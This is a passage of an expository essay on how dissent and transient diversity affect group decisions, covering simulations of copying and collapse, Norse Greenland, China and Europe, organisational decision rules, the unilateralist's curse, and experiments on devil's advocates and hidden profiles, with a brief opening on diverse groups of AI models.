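Two papers apply transient diversity to groups of AI models. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that diverse teams of AI agents are more likely to make breakthroughs than a single powerful model, partly because they won't agree too soon. One of its examples is the account of Palmer's study that Radomski and colleagues dispute. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) had groups of five copies of a model discuss a false claim and then gave them the correct information. With GPT-4o-mini, telling the copies to look for flaws whenever their answers became too similar raised the share of groups that dropped the claim by 17.7 percentage points, while giving them fixed personas lowered it by 8.1 points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the instruction to look for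 flaws made the answers more varied but didn't help the groups drop the claim. In a sample of its answers after the instruction, 94% defended the claim in a new way, compared with 24% for GPT-4o-mini.

### What it costs to keep variety

Smaldino and colleagues argue that anything that keeps a group's solutions varied for longer will improve the one it finally agrees on, as long as the problem is hard and the members want the same thing. In simulations, sparse networks, copying errors, reluctance to change and mild distrust of outsiders all do this. They also delay agreement, so a community has to decide how much time a better answer is worth. Combining two of these methods won't necessarily work better than using one, as Zollman showed with his model of stubborn scientists in a circle.

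Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare the methods and reject most of them as policy. They generally oppose limiting communication, because it wastes time on easy problems and a community may not know how hard its problem is. They make an exception for independent checks. For example, four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project each produced an image of a black hole without contacting the others. When the images were similar, the teams could be more confident that they hadn't just copied each other's mistakes.

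Confirmation bias is harder to judge. In Gabriel and O'Connor's simulations, simulated scientists were more likely to take in evidence that fitted what they already believed. Groups with a mild bias did better than groups with none because their members were slower to give up on theories. With a stronger bias, the groups split into camps that never agreed. Wu and O'Connor think encouraging the bias would be risky, since scientific communities have sometimes polarised over matters of fact, apparently harming research. Deep-seated habits of mind are also hard to adjust, so a community would be unlikely to get the amount of bias right.

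Other ways of keeping variety benefit some people at the expense of others. Suppose a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's findings, while the marginalised group pays attention to everyone's. The dominant group has less evidence, so it spends longer testing inferior options. The marginalised group learns from those tests and reaches the truth more often. Companies can gain the same advantage by reading published research while keeping their own results secret. Wu and O'Connor recommend promoting the work of marginalised researchers and requiring companies to share their findings, perhaps after a delay, rather than preserving neglect or secrecy for the sake of variety.

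Wu and O'Connor are more hopeful about funding bodies, which could give most of their money to the most promising theories and some to the rest. Scientists could then keep testing several theories while sharing all their results, and nobody would have to be biased or stubborn. But funders may not know which theories are promising, especially if experts disagree. Wu and O'Connor suggest lotteries that give favoured projects better odds without excluding the others. They also think scientists who take on unlikely projects may deserve compensation, since they are less likely to make a discovery and get the credit.

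In medicine, funding can't fully replace real disagreement. A widely accepted ethical rule allows doctors to enrol patients in a trial only if they are uncertain which treatment is better. A doctor convinced that one treatment is worse shouldn't give it to patients just because a funder wants more variety. But if doctors sincerely disagree, a funder can pay each of them to test the treatment they prefer, which can provide evidence that doctors assigned to dissent could not ethically collect.

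Most of these models assume that scientists with the same evidence would agree about which option is best. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) drops this assumption. In its main simulations, 30 scientists search among approaches that each consist of ten either-or choices. They change one choice at a time or adopt a colleague's approach, and each judges the results by her own standards. When the standards were the same, groups did best when connected in a circle, as in Zollman's model. When the standards differed, groups did best if everyone was in touch with everyone else and shared even the approaches they had just tried and rejected. An approach that was useless to one scientist could suit another, who might never hear of it in a sparse network.

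With full sharing, communities whose members scored more than about 30% of the elements differently did better than communities with uniform standards. This advantage depended on the number of points of view, and when each disputed element had only two possible scores, a community at the 30% level did worse than a uniform one. Michelini and Osorio measure success by how well each scientist's approach meets her own standards, so a community can succeed without ever agreeing. This measure is reasonable for climate modellers, who can keep their different approaches indefinitely because some want to predict global averages and others want to simulate a region. It is less reasonable for researchers who want to know what causes ulcers, because they can't all be right if they settle on different answers.

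## Whether a society without dissent is fragile

Zollman's doctors were trying to learn a fact that didn't change, but people often have to adapt to conditions that do. A crop that has fed a region for centuries may fail when the climate shifts, and by then everyone may be growing it only because everyone else does. Even a community that agreed for good reasons can be in danger if nobody would notice when those reasons no longer hold.

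### How copying could end in collapse

In 2009, the biologist Hal Whitehead and Peter Richerson, an expert on cultural evolution, published a simulation of populations whose members can learn in two ways. Individual learners find out for themselves what works, which takes time and effort. Social learners copy other people, which takes less of both. The tutorial *Model 18* uses wild mushrooms as an example. Trying them yourself is riskier than eating the ones your neighbour has eaten without getting sick.

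Earlier modellers had expected people who copy others to coexist with people who check for themselves. In a 1988 model by Alan Rogers, copiers do well while they are rare, because most of the people they copy have checked for themselves. As copiers become more common, they increasingly copy one another's outdated habits. Kandler and Laland (2013) explain in *Tradeoffs between the strength of conformity and number of conformists* that the population settles where both kinds do equally well, so some people always keep checking.

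Whitehead and Richerson modelled populations in an environment with long stretches of modest change and rare, large shifts. They think this pattern, called red noise, is typical of many historical records. *Conformists may kill civilizations* (Jones, 2009) reports that copying is the better strategy during the calmer stretches, so the population ends up with too few individual learners to cope with a large shift, and may have none. When the shift comes, people go on copying habits that no longer work, and the population shrinks and may die out.

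A calm period can quickly remove the people who test things for themselves. Suppose a good harvest is worth 10, and individual learners give up 1 of it to test which crop suits the conditions. While conditions stay the same, copiers grow the right crop without testing and keep all 10. If the two groups start out equal in size and have children in proportion to what they keep, there will be 194 copiers for every individual learner after 50 generations. A village of 200 would then have about one individual learner, and could easily lose her by chance.

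The same calculation helps explain why Whitehead and Richerson found that copiers were less likely to take over under some conditions. If the penalty for testing were only 0.2, individual learners would still make up 27% of the village after 50 generations. If the penalty were 1 but the calm lasted only ten generations, they would make up 26%. With a penalty of 1 and the full 50 generations of calm, a population of 20,000 would still have about a hundred individual learners. In the simulation, copiers were also less likely to take over if they learned from their parents or didn't favor what the majority did.

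Once everyone in the simulation was a copier, the population was likely to die out unless people preferred to copy those who were doing well. People who copy the successful can spread a good practice that one person has found by luck, whereas people who copy the majority ignore it. However, it isn't always easy to tell who is doing well. *Meta-control of social learning strategies* describes another simulation, in which copying the successful was the best way to adapt to a change when the environment was fairly predictable, but populations that copied the majority earned more when it was more uncertain.

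In Whitehead and Richerson's model, individual learners protect the population, and they can do this without being dissenters. While the climate is stable, an individual learner tests several crops and then plants the same one as everyone else. A society could therefore agree completely for 50 generations and still be safe, as long as some of its members had checked the shared belief for themselves. A contrarian who rejected the majority's crop on principle would be no better than a copier at noticing a change in the climate, though she might happen to be growing the right crop when it came. Individual learners need to disagree only after the climate changes, and the others must then be willing to follow them.

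### The Maya and the Norse

Whitehead and Richerson suggested that their model might help explain two historical collapses. Maya civilisation in southern Mexico declined sharply about 1,200 years ago, when people stopped building temples, and Norse settlers in Greenland died out after several centuries. Reason's *Conformity Kills* calls these possible examples. It says the idea that conformists might come to dominate a political system and stop others from adapting in time is speculation. The biologist Luke Rendell told Jones that conformity could plausibly have played a role in such collapses, but that models of this kind could not be tested because there was too little data on how people actually learn.

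Norse Greenland shows how hard the idea is to test. According to Jones, the settlers carried on much as they had in Scandinavia and failed to adopt the more effective methods of the Inuit. But *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* (Jackson, Arneborg and colleagues, 2018) describes settlers who changed a good deal. Chemical analysis of their bones suggests that food from the sea rose from about 40% of their diet in the eleventh century to about 80% towards the end of the settlement. Small and medium-sized farms gave up pigs, and many poor farms came to depend mainly on goats, which are hardier than cattle. The settlers also organised communal hunts for migrating seals.

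Even so, the Norse remained farmers. They had cleared land for grazing, cattle were a mark of status, and summer work on the farms competed for labour with long hunting expeditions. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the Norse adapted in small steps and that habits formed in earlier environments limited how much they could change. But the settlers also faced a climate that cooled from the middle of the thirteenth century, European trade that moved away from Norway, and new competition from Russia in walrus products. Even at its peak, around 1300, their population was probably only 1,400 to 2,200.

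This evidence fits the idea that inherited habits made the colony fragile, but it doesn't show that the settlers lacked dissenters. They didn't all farm the same way, since rich farms kept more cattle while poor ones turned to goats. Some settlers may have seen that farming was failing but been unable to leave, because Greenland had no suitable timber for building large ocean-going ships. Even identical farms wouldn't show that the farmers copied one another. In the model in *The illusion of conformity*, animals that learn only by trial and error, balancing competition against the danger from predators, can end up behaving alike without copying the majority.

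The sudden collapse of a population of social birds is better documented. Oro et al. (2023) fitted models to 40 years of changes in the population's size. Conditions at its best breeding site gradually worsened before the population unexpectedly collapsed. Oro et al. found that copying explained the collapse, because birds moved to other sites when others did. In Whitehead and Richerson's model, copying keeps people in habits that no longer work, but copying can also make a population change its behaviour very suddenly, as it did here.

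The Maya and the Norse lived long before modern communications. Dalhousie University's *Conformity kills* (2010) notes that Whitehead and Richerson's model applies best to isolated societies and is much harder to apply to a world where cultures quickly share ideas. A society that has lost its individual learners may still be able to copy a neighbour that has kept some, but this would help only if the neighbour hadn't made the same mistake.

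### When following the majority is wise

In the models, conformity means that people adopt the more common behaviour at a higher rate than its share of the population. If 70% of people have the right habit, copying one person at random gives you a 70% chance of getting it right, and copying the majority of three random people raises that to 78%. But if conditions change so that only 30% of people have the right habit, copying the majority of three lowers your chance from 30% to 22%.

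It is therefore not obvious that natural selection would favour conformity where conditions change. *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) simulates whether it would, using two behaviours, each suited to one of two environments. Individuals get imperfect evidence about which environment they are in. They follow the evidence when it is clear enough and otherwise copy others. Selection can change both how often they copy and how strongly they favour the majority when they do.

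When the environment had a 2% chance of switching in each generation, individuals evolved to copy 67% of the time and to favour the majority about as strongly as the model allowed. When the chance was 30%, they copied 20% of the time but still strongly favoured the majority. This preference nearly disappeared only when the environment switched in more than about 40% of generations.

Conformity can survive such frequent changes because so few individuals rely on it. If 80% of the population judge for themselves, and their evidence is right 84% of the time, as in these simulations, about two thirds of the population will adopt the new behaviour in the first generation after a switch. The majority is then right again, and anyone who is unsure does well to follow it. If two thirds of the population are copying, the majority takes longer to become right.

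These results don't contradict Whitehead and Richerson's. In Henrich and Boyd's model, the environment switches at a steady rate, without the long calm stretches and rare upheavals of red noise. They also studied which habits selection favours, whereas Whitehead and Richerson studied whether the population survives. A habit can benefit individuals in almost every generation and still eventually destroy the population, as nesting in the valley did.

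Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012) found that conformity is more clearly useful when conditions differ from place to place than when they change over time. Someone who moves to a mountain village will probably do well to plant what most villagers plant, because the villagers have already learned what grows there. When conditions change over time, there may be no experienced majority to copy.

Kandler and Laland looked for the mix of learners that makes a whole population best adapted. In their model, up to 15 practices compete, each suited to a different range of conditions. When conditions varied only from place to place, adding conformity raised the population's average adaptation from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also reduced the variety of practices.

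When conditions also changed over time, the best mix still had at least 55% of the population learning from others. But strong conformity helped only if a large share of people learned for themselves. New practices are rare at first, and conformists avoid whatever is rare, so a good new practice may never spread if too few people experiment.

In unstable environments, better-adapted populations also kept more practices that were useless at the time. In one setting, raising the share of individual learners from 5% to 30% greatly improved adaptation, even though the average number of useless practices rose from 0.37 to 1.25. Kandler and Laland suggest that such practices serve as a reserve, because some become useful when conditions change. In the simulations in *Social learning and memory*, individuals who can hold only one practice at a time do much worse after every change, because most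 of what they copy is out of date.

This is good evidence for keeping unpopular practices available, though people could do that without believing in them. Kandler and Laland also fixed the share of individual learners in advance, so their model doesn't show whether a population would keep the best mix. Whitehead and Richerson's simulation suggests it may not, because individual learners bear the burden of checking and others can copy what they find. A society could solve this problem by paying for the checking, much as Wei Dai's agents could have paid someone to look for flaws. For example, it could fund a research station to test crops that hardly anyone plants.

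How hard it is to learn for oneself can also affect which choices newcomers copy. In *Increased initial task difficulty drives social foragers to develop sub-optimal conformity* (2023), Marković, Aljadeff and colleagues studied this in house sparrows. They put two untrained birds with four trained ones on a board of covered food wells. The trained birds opened only covers with a particular colour or shape, although another mark also indicated food and there was less competition for those wells. In an earlier study, newcomers that already knew how to open the covers had learned to prefer the less crowded wells. In the new study, the newcomers also had to learn how to open them. Most kept choosing the same mark as the trained birds, even after they had done better with the other. If this carries over to people, apprentices who depend on others to learn a skill may also copy choices unrelated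 to that skill.

### A game that changes after round 60

*Conformity and Group Performance* (Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2023) reports an experiment on whether conformity makes human groups slower to adapt. In a game of 100 rounds, 240 university students chose between two buttons each round. Each button either won 7 points or lost 5. The first won with probability 0.9, for an average gain of 5.8 points, and the second with probability 0.7, for an average gain of 3.4. After round 60, the first button's chance of winning fell to 0.5 and its average gain to 1, so the second became the better choice. Players were told that the odds might change, but not when or how often. After every round, they saw the outcome of both buttons.

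Sixty students played alone, and half of them could see a list of all earlier results. The other 180 played in 60 groups of three. Each member chose at a separate computer, the majority decided for the group, and members could tell from the result whether the others had outvoted them. In 30 of the groups, dissent carried a small penalty. A member who disagreed with the other two lost 2 points, and the other two gained 1 each. As intended, the penalty reduced dissent. One member disagreed in 38% of decisions in these groups, compared with 62% in the others.

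The table shows how often players chose the better button:

| | Rounds 1–60 | Rounds 61–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with a penalty for dissent | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Groups without a penalty | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Individuals | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Individuals with a list of results | 0.70 | 0.60 |

After the change, the groups with the penalty did worse than chance, and their performance fell significantly more than that of the other groups. Their advantage before the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.146), so it may have been luck. Their disadvantage faded and was no longer significant in the last ten rounds, though they still chose the better button only about half the time at the end.

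Soon after the change, a member who disagreed with the other two was right more than 60% of the time. In the groups with a penalty, being outvoted strongly affected whether members changed their choice in the next round, so they tended to give up their minority view just when it was most likely to be right. In the groups without a penalty, being outvoted no longer had a clear effect.

In an earlier experiment, Lejarraga and colleagues had also found that groups did better than individuals under stable conditions but recovered more slowly from a change. They thought this was because groups remember past results too well, but Abofol and colleagues found no evidence for that. Individuals who could see every earlier result adapted about as well as those who couldn't, and groups without a penalty adapted about as well as individuals.

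Over all 100 rounds, however, the penalty made almost no difference. Groups with it chose the better button 62% of the time and groups without it 63%. Players averaged about 394 and 395 points respectively, since the penalties and bonuses cancel out within a group. If the calm had lasted 70 rounds and the groups had performed at the same rates, the groups with the penalty would have finished slightly ahead. The experiment therefore shows that conformity slows adaptation, but not that it is worse overall. A wrong choice couldn't ruin anyone in the game, and losing a few points doesn't justify much of a hedge.

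The groups also failed in a different way from Whitehead and Richerson's populations, which lost the people who would have noticed the change. Every student could still see what both buttons would have earned. But a student who suspected that the odds had changed would lose 2 points by switching first, and couldn't change the group's choice without persuading at least one other member. Kitcher's chemists were in a similar position when a new method would work only with several people. People who agreed because each had examined the evidence wouldn't be penalized for changing their minds, so the experiment is stronger evidence against punishing dissent than against honest agreement.

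### One empire and many states

For much of its history, China was a single empire, while Europe was divided among many rulers. Some historians and economists think this division helped Europe, because an emperor's mistake affected all of China, but a European king's neighbours could choose differently and learn from the results.

The best-known example is the end of the Ming dynasty's voyages. Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven huge fleets into the Indian Ocean, some of which reached East Africa. The court then stopped sending them. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that because China was politically unified, one decision could end the voyages for the whole country. Columbus, by contrast, could take his plan to one ruler after another until the Spanish monarchs agreed to pay. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng,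 2018) quotes Diamond as writing that in China one despot's decision "could and repeatedly did halt innovation".

Columbus is a good example of a hedge, partly because he was wrong. He greatly underestimated the distance from Europe to Asia, and the advisers who doubted his figures were right. But he could ask several rulers, and he needed only one to take the risk. The Ming example also shows an advantage of unity, since an emperor ordered the voyages and had the resources of a whole empire to pay for them. It isn't clear that stopping them was a mistake given what the court knew, because the fleets were expensive and China had a dangerous northern frontier to defend. The decision looks worse now because we know what European ships did later.

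The economic historian Joel Mokyr emphasises a different advantage of division. Ko and colleagues quote his observation that many of Europe's most influential and innovative intellectuals took advantage of its competing states. John Locke, for example, fled to the Dutch Republic in 1683 and returned to England only after the revolution of 1688. A thinker whom one government wanted to silence could often find safety under another, but only if that government was willing to protect him. Venice handed the philosopher Giordano Bruno over to the Inquisition in Rome, which had him burned in 1600.

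Ko and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison of China and Europe. Between AD 0 and 1800, a single authority ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 years. Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 by 1300. They attribute much of this difference to the threats each region faced. Nomads from the steppe repeatedly attacked China from the north, and small states couldn't defend themselves against these attacks. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions that a single distant capital would have struggled to handle.

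In one model, an empire avoids the cost of competition between states, so its taxes are lower and its population grows faster in peacetime. But it leaves more of its territory unprotected than rival states would, because they spend more on defence and keep armies in more places. A successful invasion or a government collapse therefore does more damage. The model predicts that China's population grew and shrank more sharply than Europe's.

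The population estimates fit this prediction. Between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol invasions, China lost about 30 million people, roughly a third of its population. The fall of the Yuan dynasty in the following century may have reduced the population by up to another 25%. After the fall of Rome, Europe had only one population collapse on a continental scale, the Black Death. A population that loses a third of its members must grow by half to recover, which takes about a century at 0.4% a year. Ko and colleagues suggest that these losses may help explain why China did not industrialise first, since much technical knowledge was held in people's heads and could die with them.

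However, the estimates are rough. Official records show China's population falling from more than 50 million to 7 million in the third century, after the Han dynasty collapsed. Much of this fall is probably due to officials failing to count people, and a modern estimate puts the later figure at 23 million. Ko and colleagues also describe the data on war deaths as highly speculative.

The effects of China's unity are also hard to separate from those of the threat from the northern steppe. In Ko and colleagues' model, this severe threat helps to cause unity and also does much of the damage when defences fail, so China might have had worse collapses than Europe even if it had been divided. In their statistical analysis of more than 2,000 years of Chinese history, each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher probability of unification in the long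 run. This supports their explanation of why China was unified, but it doesn't show how unity affected the population.

Comparing different periods gives slightly better evidence. Ko and colleagues found no visible difference in how much the two populations varied before 400, when empires ruled both regions, or between 400 and 600, when both were divided. A difference appeared only after China reunified while Europe stayed divided. Nomads had conquered northern China during the second period, so the threat from the steppe doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. But the population estimates are 50 to 200 years apart, so at most a handful cover those two centuries.

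Europe's division also had drawbacks. In 1750, European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person in taxes, or 27% of the cost of bare subsistence, compared with about 12 grams, or 6%, in China. Wars between settled states were more common in Europe, though they rarely caused a general collapse. Before 1750, only two European wars are thought to have killed more than five million people, compared with five in China. Division also gave little protection against risks that crossed borders, such as the Black Death.

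China was also the most economically developed region in the world for much of the time that it was unified, so unity can't have been an overwhelming disadvantage. China and Europe differed in geography, writing systems and religious institutions as well as politics, and Ko and colleagues accept that several such differences probably mattered. With only two regions to compare, it is hard to tell how much each difference mattered.

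Even if political division protected Europe, this wouldn't show that disagreement did. Ko and colleagues' model doesn't include differences of opinion. Its states protect more territory because each has its own army and frontier, which they could do even if all their rulers held the same beliefs. Independent rulers can also make the same mistake at the same time.

An empire can contain plenty of disagreement. In Diamond's account, a power struggle between two factions at court ended the Ming voyages. The faction that favoured the voyages lost, and there was no other Chinese ruler it could ask to pay for a fleet.

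## When one decision must bind everyone

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. A country can't fight a war in half its provinces and stay at peace in the rest to compare the results. If someone releases a fast-breeding animal where it has no predators, the neighbours get it too, even if they objected. Nobody is left living under the other option, so dissent can't spread the risk as it did for the nesting animals. Dissenters can only improve the choice, delay it or block it. How much they can do depends on the decision rule, which turns many judgments into one action.

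### Five judges and three rules

Suppose five people consider a proposal that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If the five always agree, the proposal goes ahead 10% of the time under any rule, because they all make the mistake on the same occasions. If they judge independently, the risk depends on the rule. When any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Under majority rule, at least three of them have to be wrong together, which happens 0.9% of the time. Under unanimity, all five have to be wrong, which happens 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, of the time.

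Now suppose the proposal would do good, and each person has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. A unanimity rule would block it 41% of the time, because one mistaken rejection is enough to stop it.

| | Always agree, any rule | Independent, anyone may act | Independent, majority | Independent, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful act goes ahead | 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Good act fails to go ahead | 10% | 0.001% | 0.9% | 41% |

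Whether independent judgment protects a group therefore depends on the decision rule. When any one member can act alone, five people who judge independently let through four times as many harmful proposals as five who always agree. Of these rules, only majority voting allows independence to reduce both kinds of mistake.

The figures also hold only if people's mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that all five rely on the same report, which misleads them all 5% of the time, and that each person's own mistakes bring her total error rate to 10%. A harmful proposal then goes ahead 5.1% of the time under majority rule and 5.0% under unanimity. Even unanimity can't bring the risk below 5%, because all five make the same mistake whenever the report misleads them.

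### Organisations that approve too much or too little

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz applied this kind of reasoning to firms and whole economies. They compared *hierarchies*, where a project needs approval at every level, with *polyarchies*, where any of several units can approve it. An engineer who needs approval from both a manager and a director works in a hierarchy. Columbus benefited from a polyarchy because he could take his plan from one ruler to the next.

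*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) gives the formulas for two evaluators. If each approves a certain kind of project with probability p, a polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and a hierarchy with probability p². Polyarchies therefore accept more bad projects, and hierarchies reject more good ones. If each evaluator approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the polyarchy accepts 96% of the good projects and 51% of the bad, while the hierarchy accepts 64% and 9%.

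If half of all projects are good, and a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, the hierarchy does better. Out of 100 projects it carries out 32 good and 4.5 bad ones on average, for a net gain of 27.5, compared with 22.5 for the polyarchy. If two thirds of the projects are good, the polyarchy does better, with a net gain of 47 against about 40.

The two organisations treat a project differently only when the evaluators disagree about it. The polyarchy carries out every disputed project and the hierarchy carries out none, so the polyarchy is better exactly when disputed projects are worth doing on average. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible, even when evaluators choose their standards rationally. That may be right for ordinary investments, where a failure usually costs no more than the money put in. It is much less likely to be right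 for wars or irreversible releases, because the harm from one bad decision can outweigh the gains from many good ones.

An organisation can also set up a committee and choose how many members must agree. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) shows that in a committee of fixed size, requiring more agreement reduces wrong approvals only by increasing wrong rejections. A larger committee can reduce both. In the example with 10% errors, increasing the number of independent judges from five to eleven lowers the majority's error rate from 0.9% to 0.03%. But a larger committee costs more in members' time and takes longer to agree. Moore and Shannon proved that a system can be completely reliable even if its components aren't, but Sah (1991) points out in *Fallibility in Human Organizations* that this requires an infinite number of components, and so an infinite cost.

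### The unilateralist's curse

In the mid-nineteenth century, Australia had virtually no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the story in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate that when any of several people can act alone, the person most optimistic about the action decides for everybody. Such groups will act too often even if every member is unbiased and cares only about the common good.

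In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person then has a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With four people making independent estimates, there is about a 50% chance that at least one does. With twenty, as in their hypothetical example of nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, the chance is 97%.

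The same thing happens at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. It also happens in reverse when anyone can block an action. For example, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve the national interest, but Bostrom and colleagues think others may reflect a different estimate of the common good. In those cases, the most pessimistic member decides the outcome.

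Their remedy is a *principle of conformity*. People in this position should make themselves less likely to act or block alone, until the group no longer acts or blocks too often. In the five-person example, each person would have to cut her rate of wrong approvals from 10% to 2.1% to bring the group's rate to 10%.

People can start by sharing their evidence, unless the evidence itself is dangerous. Scientists who have accidentally made a dangerous virus, for example, can't consult everyone who might publish the details without spreading those details. Someone who can't consult the others can still ask how good the action would be if all of them thought it a bad idea, because her choice matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a case where the action's true value varies around zero as widely as people's errors in estimating it. A person alone should act if her estimate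 is above 0. With two people, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people can reason this way in practice, so they also suggest that people "comply in action, defy in thought," deferring to the group while keeping their own opinion. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, though it would leave everyone exposed to that person's mistakes. A majority vote works better. If a vote isn't possible, each person can hold back unless she thinks a majority would approve. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines.

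Under such a rule, people can disagree freely without any of them imposing a mistake on the rest. Deciding who should vote is harder. If only those able to act have a vote, the electorate may lean towards action, because people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. This restriction would also exclude most of the people the action affects.

### Does history favour conformity?

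Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have done badly in the past, because dissidents and visionaries often brought about progress that most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the other people with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post, emphasizes this admission and treats it as a concession that the historical record does not support the principle.

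Bostrom and colleagues concede a little less than that. They suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones. They also argue that acting alone may have done good in the past because scholars were too deferential for other reasons, such as the power of the Church. They argue that this deference has weakened, at least in science. The imagined vote in Ellsberg's case might also have a different result if it included members of the public.

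The historical record is also a poor guide because it mixes acts that society could undo with acts that it couldn't. If a scientist publishes an unpopular theory that turns out to be wrong, others can ignore it, but nobody could recapture all the rabbits that descended from Austin's. A good record for reversible acts is therefore weak evidence about irreversible ones. The principle seems most useful for acts that are hard to reverse, as long as the people who might act don't already have a strong tendency to defer.

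Another post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, points out that people can learn from what others have chosen not to do. If many people could have released rabbits and none has, a sensible newcomer will wonder what they know. Agents who reason this way suffer less from the curse, so the 97% figure applies only to people who ignore each other's restraint. The post does not present this as a rebuttal, and this reasoning is close to one of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

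### What differing guesses add to an average

Majority rule selects the middle estimate. A group that needs a number, such as the likely cost of a dam, can also average its members' guesses. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 110. Their squared errors are 400 and 100, or 250 on average. The average guess, 95, has a squared error of only 25.

The improvement of 225 is exactly the *variance* of the guesses, meaning their average squared distance from their own average. Both guesses are 15 away from 95, and 15² is 225. For any set of guesses,

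squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses.

To see why, we can split each person's error into the difference between her guess and the group's average, and the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives the variance of the guesses plus the squared error of the group's average. The remaining terms cancel because differences from an average always add up to zero.

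If individual accuracy stays the same, a group's average is more accurate the more its members disagree. But more disagreement often comes with less individual accuracy. If a third person guesses 170, the variance of the guesses rises from 225 to 1,400, but their average squared error rises from 250 to 1,800. The group's average is now 120, and its squared error rises from 25 to 400. The average also doesn't always beat the best member. If the guesses had been 80 and 90, the average of 85 would have been worse than the guess of 90. Variety helps most when some people guess too high and others too low.

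How people come to agree also matters. If the two people who guessed 80 and 110 compare notes and both move to 95, their disagreement disappears but the group's estimate is as good as before. If the second instead defers to the first, they agree on 80, with a squared error of 400.

### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Averaging uses disagreement without any discussion. Most committees do discuss, and a dissenter may change how the others think even if she is wrong. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a *devil's advocate*, someone appointed to argue the other side, works as well as a sincere dissenter.

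Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the first of these experiments. Participants sat in fours, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. They all favoured a low sum. The messages they saw from the others were preprogrammed. In some groups everyone seemed to agree, while in others one member argued for a high sum, either as her own opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. She made the same arguments in both cases. When participants later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in favour of their original view.

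In a second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the position she was arguing, one known to disagree with it, and one whose view the group didn't know. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants suggested as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter suggested more and better solutions. The three kinds of devil's advocate had about the same effect.

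This result is odd if sincere belief makes dissent useful, because one of the devil's advocates apparently believed every word she typed. She differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to speak. Spirituality & Health suggests that people respond to the courage of someone who dissents unasked, and that they don't try to persuade someone who is playing a part. The sincere dissenter was also an accomplice working from a script, so participants responded to dissent that merely looked sincere. Both experiments measured the thoughts individuals came up with afterwards, not whether groups made better decisions.

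In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Appointing a devil's advocate may therefore be better than having no dissent, even if it is worse than having someone who speaks up unprompted.

### When each member knows something different

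Dissent might help more when members have different information. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad, while the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six attributes per candidate, selected so that the best candidate looked worse than the rest. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because a group can identify the best option only by combining what its members know.

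The students first chose a candidate on their own. The experimenters then used these choices to put together groups that agreed and groups that didn't, and each group had to reach a unanimous decision. The results for 135 groups were as follows:

| Group before discussion | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same inferior candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
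| Disagreed, and one member preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed did better even when every member was wrong at the start. They talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. One group that agreed mentioned none, and its members stopped talking once they found that they all preferred the same candidate. It made no difference whether two of the three members agreed or all three preferred different candidates.

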